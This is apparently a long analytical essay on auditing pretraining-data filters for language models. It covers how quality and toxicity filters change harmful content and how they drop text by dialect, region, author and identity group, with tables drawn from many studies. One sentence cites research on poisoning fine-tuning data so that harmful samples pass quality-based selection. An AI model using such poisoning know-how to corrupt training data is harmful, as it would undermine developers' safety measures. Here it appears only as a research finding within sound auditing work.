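The quality filter at 0.9 and the toxicity filter at 0.5 each removed about a quarter of the text, so they make a fair comparison. Quality filtering improved question answering by 1.2 per cent but increased toxic generation by 11.1 per cent, so a developer could not have relied on it for safety. Toxicity filtering reduced toxic generation by 35 per cent, but it worsened question answering by 2 per cent and made the model slightly worse at recognising toxic text.

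A caption in the paper says that quality filtering reduced the ability to identify toxicity, but the figures below it show a small improvement at three of the four cut-offs, and the main text also describes an improvement.

The increase in toxic generation is less certain than it looks in the table. The team trained only one model for each setting, and their results include two different scores for the unfiltered C4 model. When the prompt mentioned gender, race or religion, 3.4 per cent of its continuations were toxic by one score and 3.9 per cent by the other. The increases reported for the quality filters use the lower baseline, and with the higher one they shrink to between roughly 3 and 6 per cent. Toxic generation still rises at every cut-off, mainly because the filtered models more often produced toxic text after a harmless prompt. This is enough evidence to reject the idea that this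 quality filter made the model safer, but not to establish how much more toxic the model became.

The fall in toxic generation after toxicity filtering is much larger than this noise, though part of it may arise because Perspective API both selected the text to remove and scored the model's output. Any abuse that the classifier fails to detect would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results. Longpre and colleagues point out that the loss in question answering may also have a simpler cause, because removing text of any kind tends to hurt performance.

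### Why toxic documents can score well

Longpre and colleagues found that, in both datasets, documents with high toxicity scores scored higher on quality than those with low toxicity scores. They saw little difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content between documents the classifier rated as high quality and those it rated as low quality.

Books are part of the explanation. The Pile's book collection had much more profane, toxic and sexual text than the dataset average, and higher predicted quality. A novel may contain swearing, violence and erotic scenes in carefully edited sentences, and a classifier that learned from books will give high scores to web text that reads like a book. The highly toxic documents were also long, averaging 2.5 times the normal length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile, which would fit with many of them being stories.

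The team also trained models on the Pile with one source left out. Removing books, which made up 7 per cent of the data in that experiment, reduced toxic generation by 6.2 per cent and the model's ability to identify toxicity by 1.3 per cent. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2 per cent, increased toxic generation by 4.2 per cent. A reference set of Wikipedia and books therefore combines a source that seems to make models less toxic with one that seems to make them more toxic.

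Removing the highest-quality text from C4 increased toxic generation by 9.7 per cent, so books can't be the whole explanation. If high-quality text were simply more toxic, removing it should have reduced toxic generation. The only explanation Longpre and colleagues offered was that a single number is a limited way to describe quality. Chance may account for some of the increase, because they did only one training run for each filter.

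### Newer datasets and educational filters

Mendu and colleagues used their GPT-4o prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are both drawn from Common Crawl and cleaned with rules, without a quality classifier. Dividing the toxic share in FineWeb by the share in Common Crawl gives a rough enrichment ratio for FineWeb's cleaning. The ratio is rough because the samples contain different pages and rounding has a large effect on the smallest figures.

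| Kind of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb | FineWeb ÷ Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| Ideological harm, such as health disinformation | 0.24% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.82% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Self-inflicted, such as extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 0.95 |

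After FineWeb's cleaning, the share of sexual content fell by more than half, while the share of self-inflicted harm nearly doubled. The last row alone shows almost no difference in harm. The auditor needs a ratio for each kind of harm because a developer could truthfully report the first change and omit the second.

Common Crawl has more shopping pages than the other two datasets, which have more news, health and social topics. Removing a harmless shopping page raises the share of everything left, whether harmful or not. The same effect could push a quality filter's ratio above 1, since much of the junk on the web is harmless. Pages that discuss harm without promoting it make up 3.4 per cent of Common Crawl and 10.6 per cent of FineWeb. A word list that counted these pages as harmful would show a sharp rise in harm, much of it from news reports and medical advice.

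Educational filters such as FineWeb-Edu's might do better, and at least one developer has assumed that they do. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models, describes a toxicity filter for web data but exempts FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, a version of DCLM's data filtered with the same educational classifier. A footnote says these datasets are "considered filtered already" because of the selective education-related prompt. That prompt doesn't mention harm. The developers turned a quality score into a merged one by using it in place of a toxicity filter. Their sources also include a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, with a threshold of 2 instead of 3, so an auditor would need to test the assumption at both thresholds.

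Two comparisons give this some indirect support. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu and found that the FineWeb-Edu pages had more about education and history and less about entertainment. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found that DCLM's filter kept far more comment sections and creative writing than the educational filter did. Insults are common in comment threads, and creative writing includes erotic stories, so an educational filter should have a ratio below 1 for toxic language and sexual content, and probably a lower one than DCLM's filter.

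The same reasoning is less reassuring for other harms. Wettig and colleagues found that both filters increased the share of pages about health and politics, where one would expect to find dangerous diets and political disinformation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz got some pages past the educational filter just by rewriting them to sound like Wikipedia, so a calm, well-organised page of bad medical advice might pass too.

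Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Pretraining* that educational filtering leaves some sensitive material in the data. They scored FineWeb-Edu for safety and had a language model rewrite the unsafe pages with more context. One page they give as an example catalogues a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota without explaining what happened. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a standard mix of FineWeb-Edu, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Before any safety training, it complied with 44 per cent of their harmful prompts, so training mostly on educational text isn't enough to make a model safe. They didn't train a similar model on unfiltered web text, so the result doesn't show whether educational text helps.

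Existing data could show whether filtering by educational rating removes harmful text. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini give safety scores to pages from the same part of FineWeb that Penedo and colleagues used to train the educational classifier. Matching the safety scores to the educational ratings would give an enrichment ratio at every threshold from 1 to 5. An auditor would then have to run the classifier on the same pages, because its scores can differ from the ratings it learned to predict.

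Some people also try to get harmful text past quality scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that selecting fine-tuning data by quality only partly protects against deliberately harmful data.

### What would count as a pass

If the ratio's whole margin of error lies below 1 at the threshold the developer uses, the result supports only a weak claim, that the score reduces the share of the kind of harmful text tested. If the score passes this test for sexual content but fails it for self-harm, the developer can keep the claim about sexual content and should drop the one about self-harm.

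A developer who claims that a score removes harmful text should set a target before the test. Suppose the target is to reduce pages about self-inflicted harm to 0.1 per cent of the total, down from 1.6 per cent in FineWeb. The ratio must then be no higher than 0.0625. If the filter keeps 9 per cent of all pages, it can keep only about 0.56 per cent of the harmful ones, or one in 180. If the auditor tests 540 harmful pages and the filter keeps none, the score meets the target with about 95 per cent confidence. None of the ratios in this section comes close to 0.0625, although a dedicated safety filter might reach it.

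Meeting the target does not guarantee that the finished model will be safe, so the developer needs to test the model as well as the data. Maini and colleagues trained one model only on the text with the safest rating and another on the unfiltered mix. After both models had gone through safety training and then ordinary training on mathematics problems, the first complied with 43.8 per cent of harmful requests and the second with 38.8 per cent.

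The score should also pass this test when the harmful sample contains only well-written pages. An auditor can ask people to split the harmful sample into well-written and badly written halves, ignoring the content, and calculate the ratio for each. If the ratio is low only for the badly written half, the score is detecting bad writing rather than harm, and anyone could get a harmful page past it by having a language model tidy the prose.

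## Measuring losses by dialect and by author

A score that removes harmful text may also drop harmless writing, and may drop some groups' writing more often than others'. An auditor can measure this without training a model, by comparing what share of each group's text survives. The hard part is identifying who wrote each text. Researchers have used dialect classifiers, publishers' locations, authors' descriptions of themselves and matched pairs of texts, all of which can mislead.

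### The keep-rate ratio

The *keep-rate ratio* is one group's keep rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a filter keeps 6 per cent of the harmless posts in one dialect and 9 per cent of those in standard English, the ratio is 0.67. A ratio of 1 means that both groups' text survives equally often. The audit goes as follows:

1. Choose the groups, including the comparison group, before looking at any scores.
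2. Identify each group's text, and have people who know the dialect or community check a sample of the labels.
3. Set aside the documents that readers judge harmful, because the developer meant to lose those.
4. Apply the filter at the developer's own threshold, and calculate the keep rates and their ratio with a margin of error.
5. Repeat the comparison among documents of similar length from the same kind of source.
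6. Repeat it at every stage of the pipeline, using only the text that survived the stage before.

For the margin of error, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two keep rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of documents tested. The natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about

√[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)].

Adding and subtracting 1.96 times this figure, then converting back from logarithms, gives a 95 per cent interval. With 500 documents in each group and keep rates of 6 and 9 per cent, the interval runs from 0.43 to 1.04, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the filter treats both groups alike. Narrowing it to about 10 per cent either way would take about 11,000 documents per group. A filter that keeps more of the text needs far fewer documents. With keep rates of 58 and 94 per cent, 500 per group give an interval of 0.57 to 0.67.

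The last step matters because the ratios multiply. A dialect with a ratio of 0.9 at the language filter, 0.85 at the formatting rules and 0.7 at the quality score ends up with an overall ratio of 0.54, and the quality score accounts for only part of that loss. Much of the text never reaches the score. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes a pool in which 28.2 per cent of the data passed the English filter and 13 per cent passed a fuller set of rules that included that filter. Most of what an English filter drops is in other languages, but it can drop English dialects too.

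### Labelling text with a dialect classifier

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version made without its blocklist of obscene words. The researchers thought it infeasible, and ethically questionable, to work out who had written each page, so they labelled the dialect instead. Their classifier learned from 60 million tweets with known locations, using census data on race and ethnicity to associate words with populations. It gives each document a probability for each of four categories, and the researchers used the most probable category as the label.

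| Classifier's label | Removed by the blocklist | Kept | Keep-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| Other English | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1 (comparison group) |

The blocklist filters only for safety, so these ratios show how a crude test for harm can affect text in a dialect before any judgment of quality.

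In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on both versions of C4. They counted 447,032 documents in African American Language (AAL) before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, so the blocklist kept 63 per cent rather than 58. With this many documents, chance can't explain the difference between the two rates, which presumably comes from how each team processed the text. They also found that the blocklist changed the mix of AAL features in the data. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards.

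Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and Ask-LLM. Their test documents came from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection. They took 235,490 that the dialect classifier had labelled AAL with at least 80 per cent probability, and an equal number that it had labelled White-aligned at the same threshold. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in formal English.

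These are differences in average score, and their effect on keep rates depends on the threshold. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for dialect text is 0.3 lower. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of the comparison group would keep 84 per cent of the dialect text, a ratio of 0.93. A filter that keeps 10 per cent of the comparison group would keep 5.7 per cent, a ratio of 0.57.

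The shares of AAL in finished datasets suggest that strict filters do have large effects. Deas and colleagues labelled 0.18 per cent of RedPajama-v2 as AAL, 0.03 per cent of FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, so dividing its share by FineWeb's gives AAL's keep rate relative to all text, which is 0.03. A document labelled AAL was therefore about a thirtieth as likely to be kept as the average document. The same division doesn't work for RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb, because neither is a selection from the other.

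### Correcting for wrong labels

All these figures depend on the dialect classifier, which is often wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three AAL speakers with a background in linguistics or language technology to read 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled AAL.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Texts in which readers found features of AAL |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
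| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 23.0% |

Raising the threshold makes the labels less accurate here, though it would normally make them cleaner. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, that contain words the classifier associates with AAL. These errors weaken the test of 16 filters, which used only labels with a probability of at least 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of its "AAL" documents contained no AAL, and some were spam that a quality filter ought to drop.

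When the share of correct labels (the *precision*) is known, an auditor can correct the keep rate. The observed rate is a mixture:

observed = precision × true rate + (1 − precision) × rate for mislabelled text.

Suppose a filter keeps 70 per cent of the documents labelled as dialect and 90 per cent of all other text, and 60 per cent of the dialect labels are correct. If mislabelled documents are also kept at 90 per cent, they contribute 0.4 × 90 = 36 points to the observed 70. The other 34 points come from real dialect text, which makes up 60 per cent of the group, so its true keep rate is 34 / 0.6, or about 57 per cent. Correcting for the label errors lowers the ratio of the dialect keep rate to the rate for other text from 0.78 to 0.63.

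The assumption about mislabelled text is risky, and for C4 it can't be right. With an observed rate of 58 per cent, a background rate of 93.8 per cent and a precision of 40 per cent, the formula gives a true keep rate of 4 per cent, and with any precision below 38 per cent it gives a negative rate. Mislabelled pages must have passed the blocklist less often than ordinary pages, which would make sense if many were lists of rap songs with obscene titles.

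An auditor can avoid the assumption by having people check the labels before and after filtering. The true keep rate is then the observed rate multiplied by the labels' precision after filtering and divided by their precision before it. In the example above, if readers confirmed 60 per cent of the labels before the filter and 49 per cent after it, the true rate would be 70 × 0.49 / 0.60, which is again 57 per cent. The percentages in the table of readers' judgements can't be used for either precision, because three-quarters of the texts had survived the blocklist and the rest came from the version without it. Deas and colleagues report that readers found AAL more often in the unfiltered portion, which suggests that the blocklist kept less of the real AAL than the observed 58 or 63 per cent.

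A text can also contain features of AAL without coming from someone who speaks it. Readers thought 51 per cent of the texts with such features in filtered C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person, and the rest included advertisements in which companies imitated AAL and forum posts that exaggerated it. The classifier had also selected a passage in Hawai'ian Creole. Removing a caricature doesn't harm AAL speakers, so an auditor who counts it as a loss will overstate the damage.

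About 12 per cent of the AAL-labelled documents in filtered C4, and nearly 15 per cent in the version without the blocklist, shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Hip-hop is an important part of Black culture, but its lyrics differ from the way people talk to a chatbot. Of the 16 filters, 11 gave higher scores to transcripts of natural AAL conversation than to tweets or lyrics, and 12 gave higher scores to tweets than to lyrics. An auditor should therefore report results for conversation, social media and lyrics separately.

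Setting aside harmful documents also takes several readers. Deas and colleagues asked readers whether a text was appropriate for a language model to produce, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Their agreement on whether a text reinforced a stereotype was no better than chance.

### Location and school

Using a publisher's location avoids labeling dialect. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched each school to census data for its area. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description and calculated an average score for each school.

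Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, and so did larger schools. A regression on 968 schools estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. On a scale from 0 to 100, an average score 1 point higher went with any one of these differences:

- an urban share of the population 14 percentage points higher
- a share of adults with degrees 17 percentage points higher
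- homes worth twice as much
- four times as many students.

Each effect is small, and together the factors explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, but the effects add up. The regression puts a school in an entirely urban county about 13 points ahead of one in an entirely rural county when the urban county has four times as many students, homes worth four times as much and a share of graduates 50 points higher.

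GPT-3's rule for keeping documents would magnify that difference. An article that scores 0.33 has about a 1 per cent chance of being kept, while one that scores 0.20 has about a 0.5 per cent chance, which gives a keep-rate ratio of about 0.5. Scores vary widely within a school, so an auditor should calculate the chance for each article and then average the chances.

Students at richer schools may write better, so Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the classifier measures writing skill. They used it to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more, and answers to a question about advertising scored 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question. The classifier also gave similar scores to news from factually reliable and unreliable outlets. It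 is therefore a poor measure of merit, and comparing the scores of groups who write about different subjects can mislead.

Length can distort the comparison too. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces from the school papers, doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points. In the test of 16 filters, the White-aligned documents were on average 54 per cent longer than the AAL ones. If length had the same effect there, this difference alone would raise the White-aligned documents' scores on GPT-3's classifier by about 5 points.

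An auditor can check for this by calculating the ratio within narrow bands of length, preferably measured in characters. Counting tokens would make dialect text look longer than it is, because current models split AAL into slightly more tokens per word (Yang 2026, *The Dialect Tax*). The adjusted ratio only helps to explain the loss, so the unadjusted ratio is still worth reporting. If a community mostly writes short posts, a filter that drops short posts removes its language, even if the filter is only responding to length.

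### Authors' descriptions of themselves

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million "about" pages, where website owners introduce themselves, and paired each with another page chosen at random from the same site. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries from the "about" pages, then ran ten filters on the other pages. Five of the filters were quality models, four identified English, and one was a set of rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. For most of the models, the team looked at which pages remained if only the top-scoring 10 per cent were kept, and which were lost if only the bottom 10 per cent were removed.

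Keep rates differed widely by the site author's occupation. With a classifier like GPT-3's, the strict setting kept 38 per cent of pages from correspondents' sites, almost four times the average. The loose setting dropped 33 per cent of pages from home inspectors' sites, so it kept them at 0.74 times the average rate. Much of this difference comes from subject matter, since correspondents write news and the classifier was trained partly on news. All five quality models also gave slightly lower scores to pages linked to less prestigious occupations.

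Lucy and colleagues expected organisations' pages to fare better under the filters than individuals' pages, because organisations can pay for professional editing, but found the opposite. The Gopher rules removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages, so the share of organisations' pages kept was 0.97 times the share for individuals. Individuals still did better on nearly all the filters when the team compared pages on the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more strings that weren't words. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the group with less polished writing always loses more pages.

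This method relies on what people choose to say about themselves. It leaves out anyone who posts in forums but has no website. The team also chose not to extract race or gender, which people state less often and a program could easily get wrong.

### Matched pairs and reward models

A more controlled test is to write the same content in two dialects and score both versions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, a filter keeps both versions of 600, only the standard version of 150, only the dialect version of 50 and neither version of 200. It keeps 75 per cent of the standard versions and 65 per cent of the dialect versions, so the ratio is 0.87. The evidence of a dialect effect comes from the 200 texts for which the filter keeps only one version. If dialect made no difference, these would split about evenly, and a split of 150 to 50 is very unlikely to be chance.

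*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used matched pairs to test 17 reward models. Reward models typically learn from preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they merge the two into one score, which is used in training after pretraining.

The team started with 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They converted all the text into African American Language (AAL) with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation, both checked by AAL speakers. They then counted how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. Accuracy was lower in AAL for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the errors concerned safety. When the prompt was a request for a partner's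 iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher in AAL.

They also compared the scores for the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream English version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Conventionally, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no clear difference.

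Both sets of pairs have weaknesses. Rule-based AAL can sound odd, and speakers rated the respelled text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised awkward writing. Most of the human-written pairs came from tweets that paid workers had "translated" into standard English. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), the workers' instructions led them to change vocabulary and formality as well as dialect, and told them to remove emoticons, so these pairs differ in more than dialect. They also lacked the prompts that reward models normally expect.

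Newer results are also mixed. Yang found that reward models scored isolated words higher if they occur only in AAL than if they occur only in standard English. In full reasoning problems, the models scored dialect lower, but the size of the penalty varied with the task and the model. An auditor therefore has to test the reward model a developer uses, on the kind of text it will score.

Lower reward model scores for AAL answers aren't always a mistake. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models in *Rejected Dialects* preferred an answer in mainstream English, but the paper cites a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

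### English outside the United States

Most of this research concerns American dialects, but *AboutMe* includes websites from around the world. The Gopher rules removed 31 per cent of the pages associated with Eastern Asia and 26 per cent of those associated with Northern Europe, a keep-rate ratio of 0.93. Lucy and colleagues also report that CLD2, a language identifier, was 2.4 times as likely to remove East Asian pages as Northern European ones. CLD2 removed only about 5 per cent of all pages, however, so its keep-rate ratio could be similar. If it removed 4 per cent of the Northern European pages, it would have removed 9.6 per cent of the East Asian ones, a keep-rate ratio of 0.94.

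Some of the gap comes from subject matter, since 29 per cent of the East Asian sites fell into a single low-scoring topic about equipment. After adjusting for topic and length, Asian sites still had the lowest scores from every language identifier. The team found that this was partly because the identifiers misclassified English text full of foreign names as another language, and partly because some pages did mix English with a second language.

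An auditor can compare national varieties of English by their spelling, without a dialect classifier. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining datasets. British spellings made up 25 per cent of the matches in C4 and 23 per cent in RefinedWeb, another filtered web dataset. These figures don't show whether filtering favours American English, because there is no count for the unfiltered crawl. An auditor could test this by counting the same spellings before and after a filter. Reward models may have a stronger American bias, since American forms made up 87 per cent of the matches in the safety preference data that Nayeem and Rafiei examined.

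A filter that drops text a language model finds hard to predict would probably remove a lot of Singaporean English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that rewriting exam questions in other dialects made them much harder for a model trained on FineWeb to predict, and that Singaporean English caused the largest change. The experiment did not apply a filter, though.

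Keep rates can also differ between countries for reasons unrelated to language. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes cleaning a set of national collections of English for training. The cleaning kept all the British and Nigerian text, but only 41.5 per cent of the Indian text and 38 per cent of the Canadian text. The paper attributes the differences to formatting, transcription quality and missing text. Without the Canadian figure, the ratio of 0.42 between India's keep rate and Britain's could be mistaken for severe discrimination.

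### When there was little text to begin with

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may have more influence than filters, because natural AAL conversation of the kind they tested is rare online. In their figures for C4, documents labelled AAL made up 0.11 per cent of the data before the blocklist and 0.07 per cent after it, so AAL would still have been very scarce without the blocklist. Pages hosted in some countries are also scarce. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers, but in a sample of pages from the finished C4 it hosted 0.03 per cent as many as the United States. Websites often use servers abroad, so this figure may understate how many pages came from Nigeria.

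But even the version of C4 without the blocklist had been filtered. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, earlier cleaning had cut 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million. It dropped lines that didn't end in punctuation and documents with fewer than five sentences, and casual writing often breaks both rules. Earlier filters may therefore have caused some of the apparent scarcity. An auditor can check this by labelling a sample of the 1.1 billion documents.

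The reply is also weaker for strict filters. C4's blocklist removed about two-fifths of the AAL-labelled documents. At FineWeb-Edu's ratio of 0.03, a developer would need roughly 30 times as much AAL in the source to match FineWeb's AAL share before educational filtering.

For a loose filter, adding text may be the easier remedy. About 166,000 new documents would replace all the AAL-labelled text that C4's blocklist removed, without restoring the pornography it also removed. The new documents would need to come from willing speakers, because Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without the community's consent could put people's privacy at risk.

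## Measuring losses by topic and by kind of writing

Losses by topic can differ from losses by author. A transgender woman's post about bicycle repair may never mention gender, while a newspaper profile of her probably will. A filter could keep her own writing but drop most of what other people write about her. It could also keep pages on a subject only when they read like an encyclopedia. An auditor can measure these losses with the keep-rate ratio, as for dialects, but needs texts labeled by identity term, topic and register rather than by author.

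### Text that mentions a group

To measure losses of identity mentions, an auditor lists the words for each group and follows the same steps with the documents that contain them. The list should include the everyday words that a group's members use as well as the official terms.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four training-data filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 103,000 English pages in Common Crawl. Two of the filters are word lists. One is Hatebase, which contains racist and misogynist slurs, and the other is Shutterstock, the paper's name for the list of obscene words behind C4's blocklist. The other two filters are classifiers, Dolma's fastText model and HateBERT, which was trained on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails are Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which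 came with an academic safety benchmark. To identify the groups mentioned in the sentences, the team matched words for genders and nationalities and looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
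| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. The other three filters showed little difference, except that Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often, because its slurs mostly target other groups. The paper's summary describes over-flagging "across systems", so it is too broad.

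The figures for Central America are the most extreme. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9 per cent of mentions of the region, compared with 26.2 per cent for the other regions combined and 6.5 per cent for Western Europe. A list of sexual words matched 99.3 per cent of the sentences about Central America, so many of them probably come from pornography or escort advertising, and most of the flags could be correct. The paper's margins of error for these rates also treat every sentence as independent, which makes them too narrow if hundreds of sentences came from a few sites. An auditor should read a sample of the sentences before concluding that a filter is biased against a region.

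The team calculated these percentages from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, not from ordinary web text. That choice can create a gap between groups by itself. For example, the Shutterstock list might flag 2 per cent of all sentences about each group, while the other filters flag a further 2 per cent of cisgender mentions but only 0.6 per cent of transgender ones. The list would then account for 50 per cent of the flagged sentences in the first group and 77 per cent in the second. Those figures are close to the published ones, even though the list in this example flags both groups at the same rate.

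The published rates don't quite fit the description either. If each sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100 per cent for each group, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3 per cent. The direction of the differences may still be right, but the rates don't reliably show how much text about each group a developer would lose.

Sexual vocabulary could also explain part of the guardrails' gap. Qwen3Guard and the Shutterstock list agree with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A guardrail that flagged 70 per cent of sentences containing a word on the list and 20 per cent of the rest, regardless of whom they mentioned, would flag 44 per cent of the cisgender mentions and 58 per cent of the transgender ones. At those assumed rates, sexual words would account for more than half of Qwen3Guard's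 gap.

An auditor can separate the two explanations by comparing the groups only in sentences without sexual words. The auditor can also change or remove just the identity term in a sentence. If a filter flags "my transgender cousin opened a bakery" but not "my cousin opened a bakery", the word "transgender" caused the flag.

### What two readers would have kept

A higher flag rate is a fault only if the flagged text is harmless. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics undergraduates, both interns on the project, to read 500 of the sentences and weigh the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which the students would have kept.

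The two readers gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time. Because both kept most sentences, they would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. They also made opposite decisions on similar text. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but marked 22, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, for keeping because those sentences made sex workers visible.

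The sample exaggerates disagreement because the team chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed. Suppose readers would keep 95 per cent of sentences that only one system flags and 60 per cent of those that most systems flag. If the first kind makes up 90 per cent of the sample but 70 per cent of all flagged text, readers would keep 91.5 per cent of the sample but only 84.5 per cent of all flagged text. An auditor who oversamples disagreement needs to weight each pattern of flags by how common it is in all flagged text.

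The readers also saw only single sentences, while many filters drop whole documents. An abusive page may contain sentences that look harmless alone, and a sentence that looks abusive may be a quotation in a news report. The paper doesn't break down the readers' decisions by identity group, so it can't show that harmless transgender mentions were flagged more often than harmless cisgender ones. It does give good reason to think the filters flag a lot of harmless text.

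The filters also missed harmful text. None of the four flagged an advertisement for cannabis sweets. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails classified between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent as unsafe. Most of those that Llama-Guard classified as unsafe concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters covers. MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxic and prejudiced language, which three of the filters target.

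Not all of these verdicts can count as missed harm, because the readers would have kept nine in ten of the sentences that guardrails flagged. If they kept the same share of the 2,948 that MD-Judge flagged, only about 250 would be worth removing. The guardrails can help an auditor find candidates, but people still need to read the candidates.

### Opposite effects on men and women

Stranisci and Hardmeier give a better estimate of how much text a filter removes, because they started from all sentences that named a person, not just the flagged ones. They linked the names to Wikidata and sorted the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their figures covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions, two-thirds of them of Western men. The table shows the percentage that each filter removed.

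| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, Wikipedia examples | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
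| Quality, OpenWebText examples | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

In most cases, the harm filters removed more mentions of women than of men, while both quality filters removed more mentions of men. When we combine the two origins, the Shutterstock list removed 4.0 per cent of women's mentions and 2.2 per cent of men's. A mention of a woman was nearly twice as likely to be removed, but the list kept so much text that the ratio of women's keep rate to men's was 0.98. The classifier trained on OpenWebText removed 33 per cent of women's mentions and 44 per cent of men's, a keep-rate ratio of 1.20.

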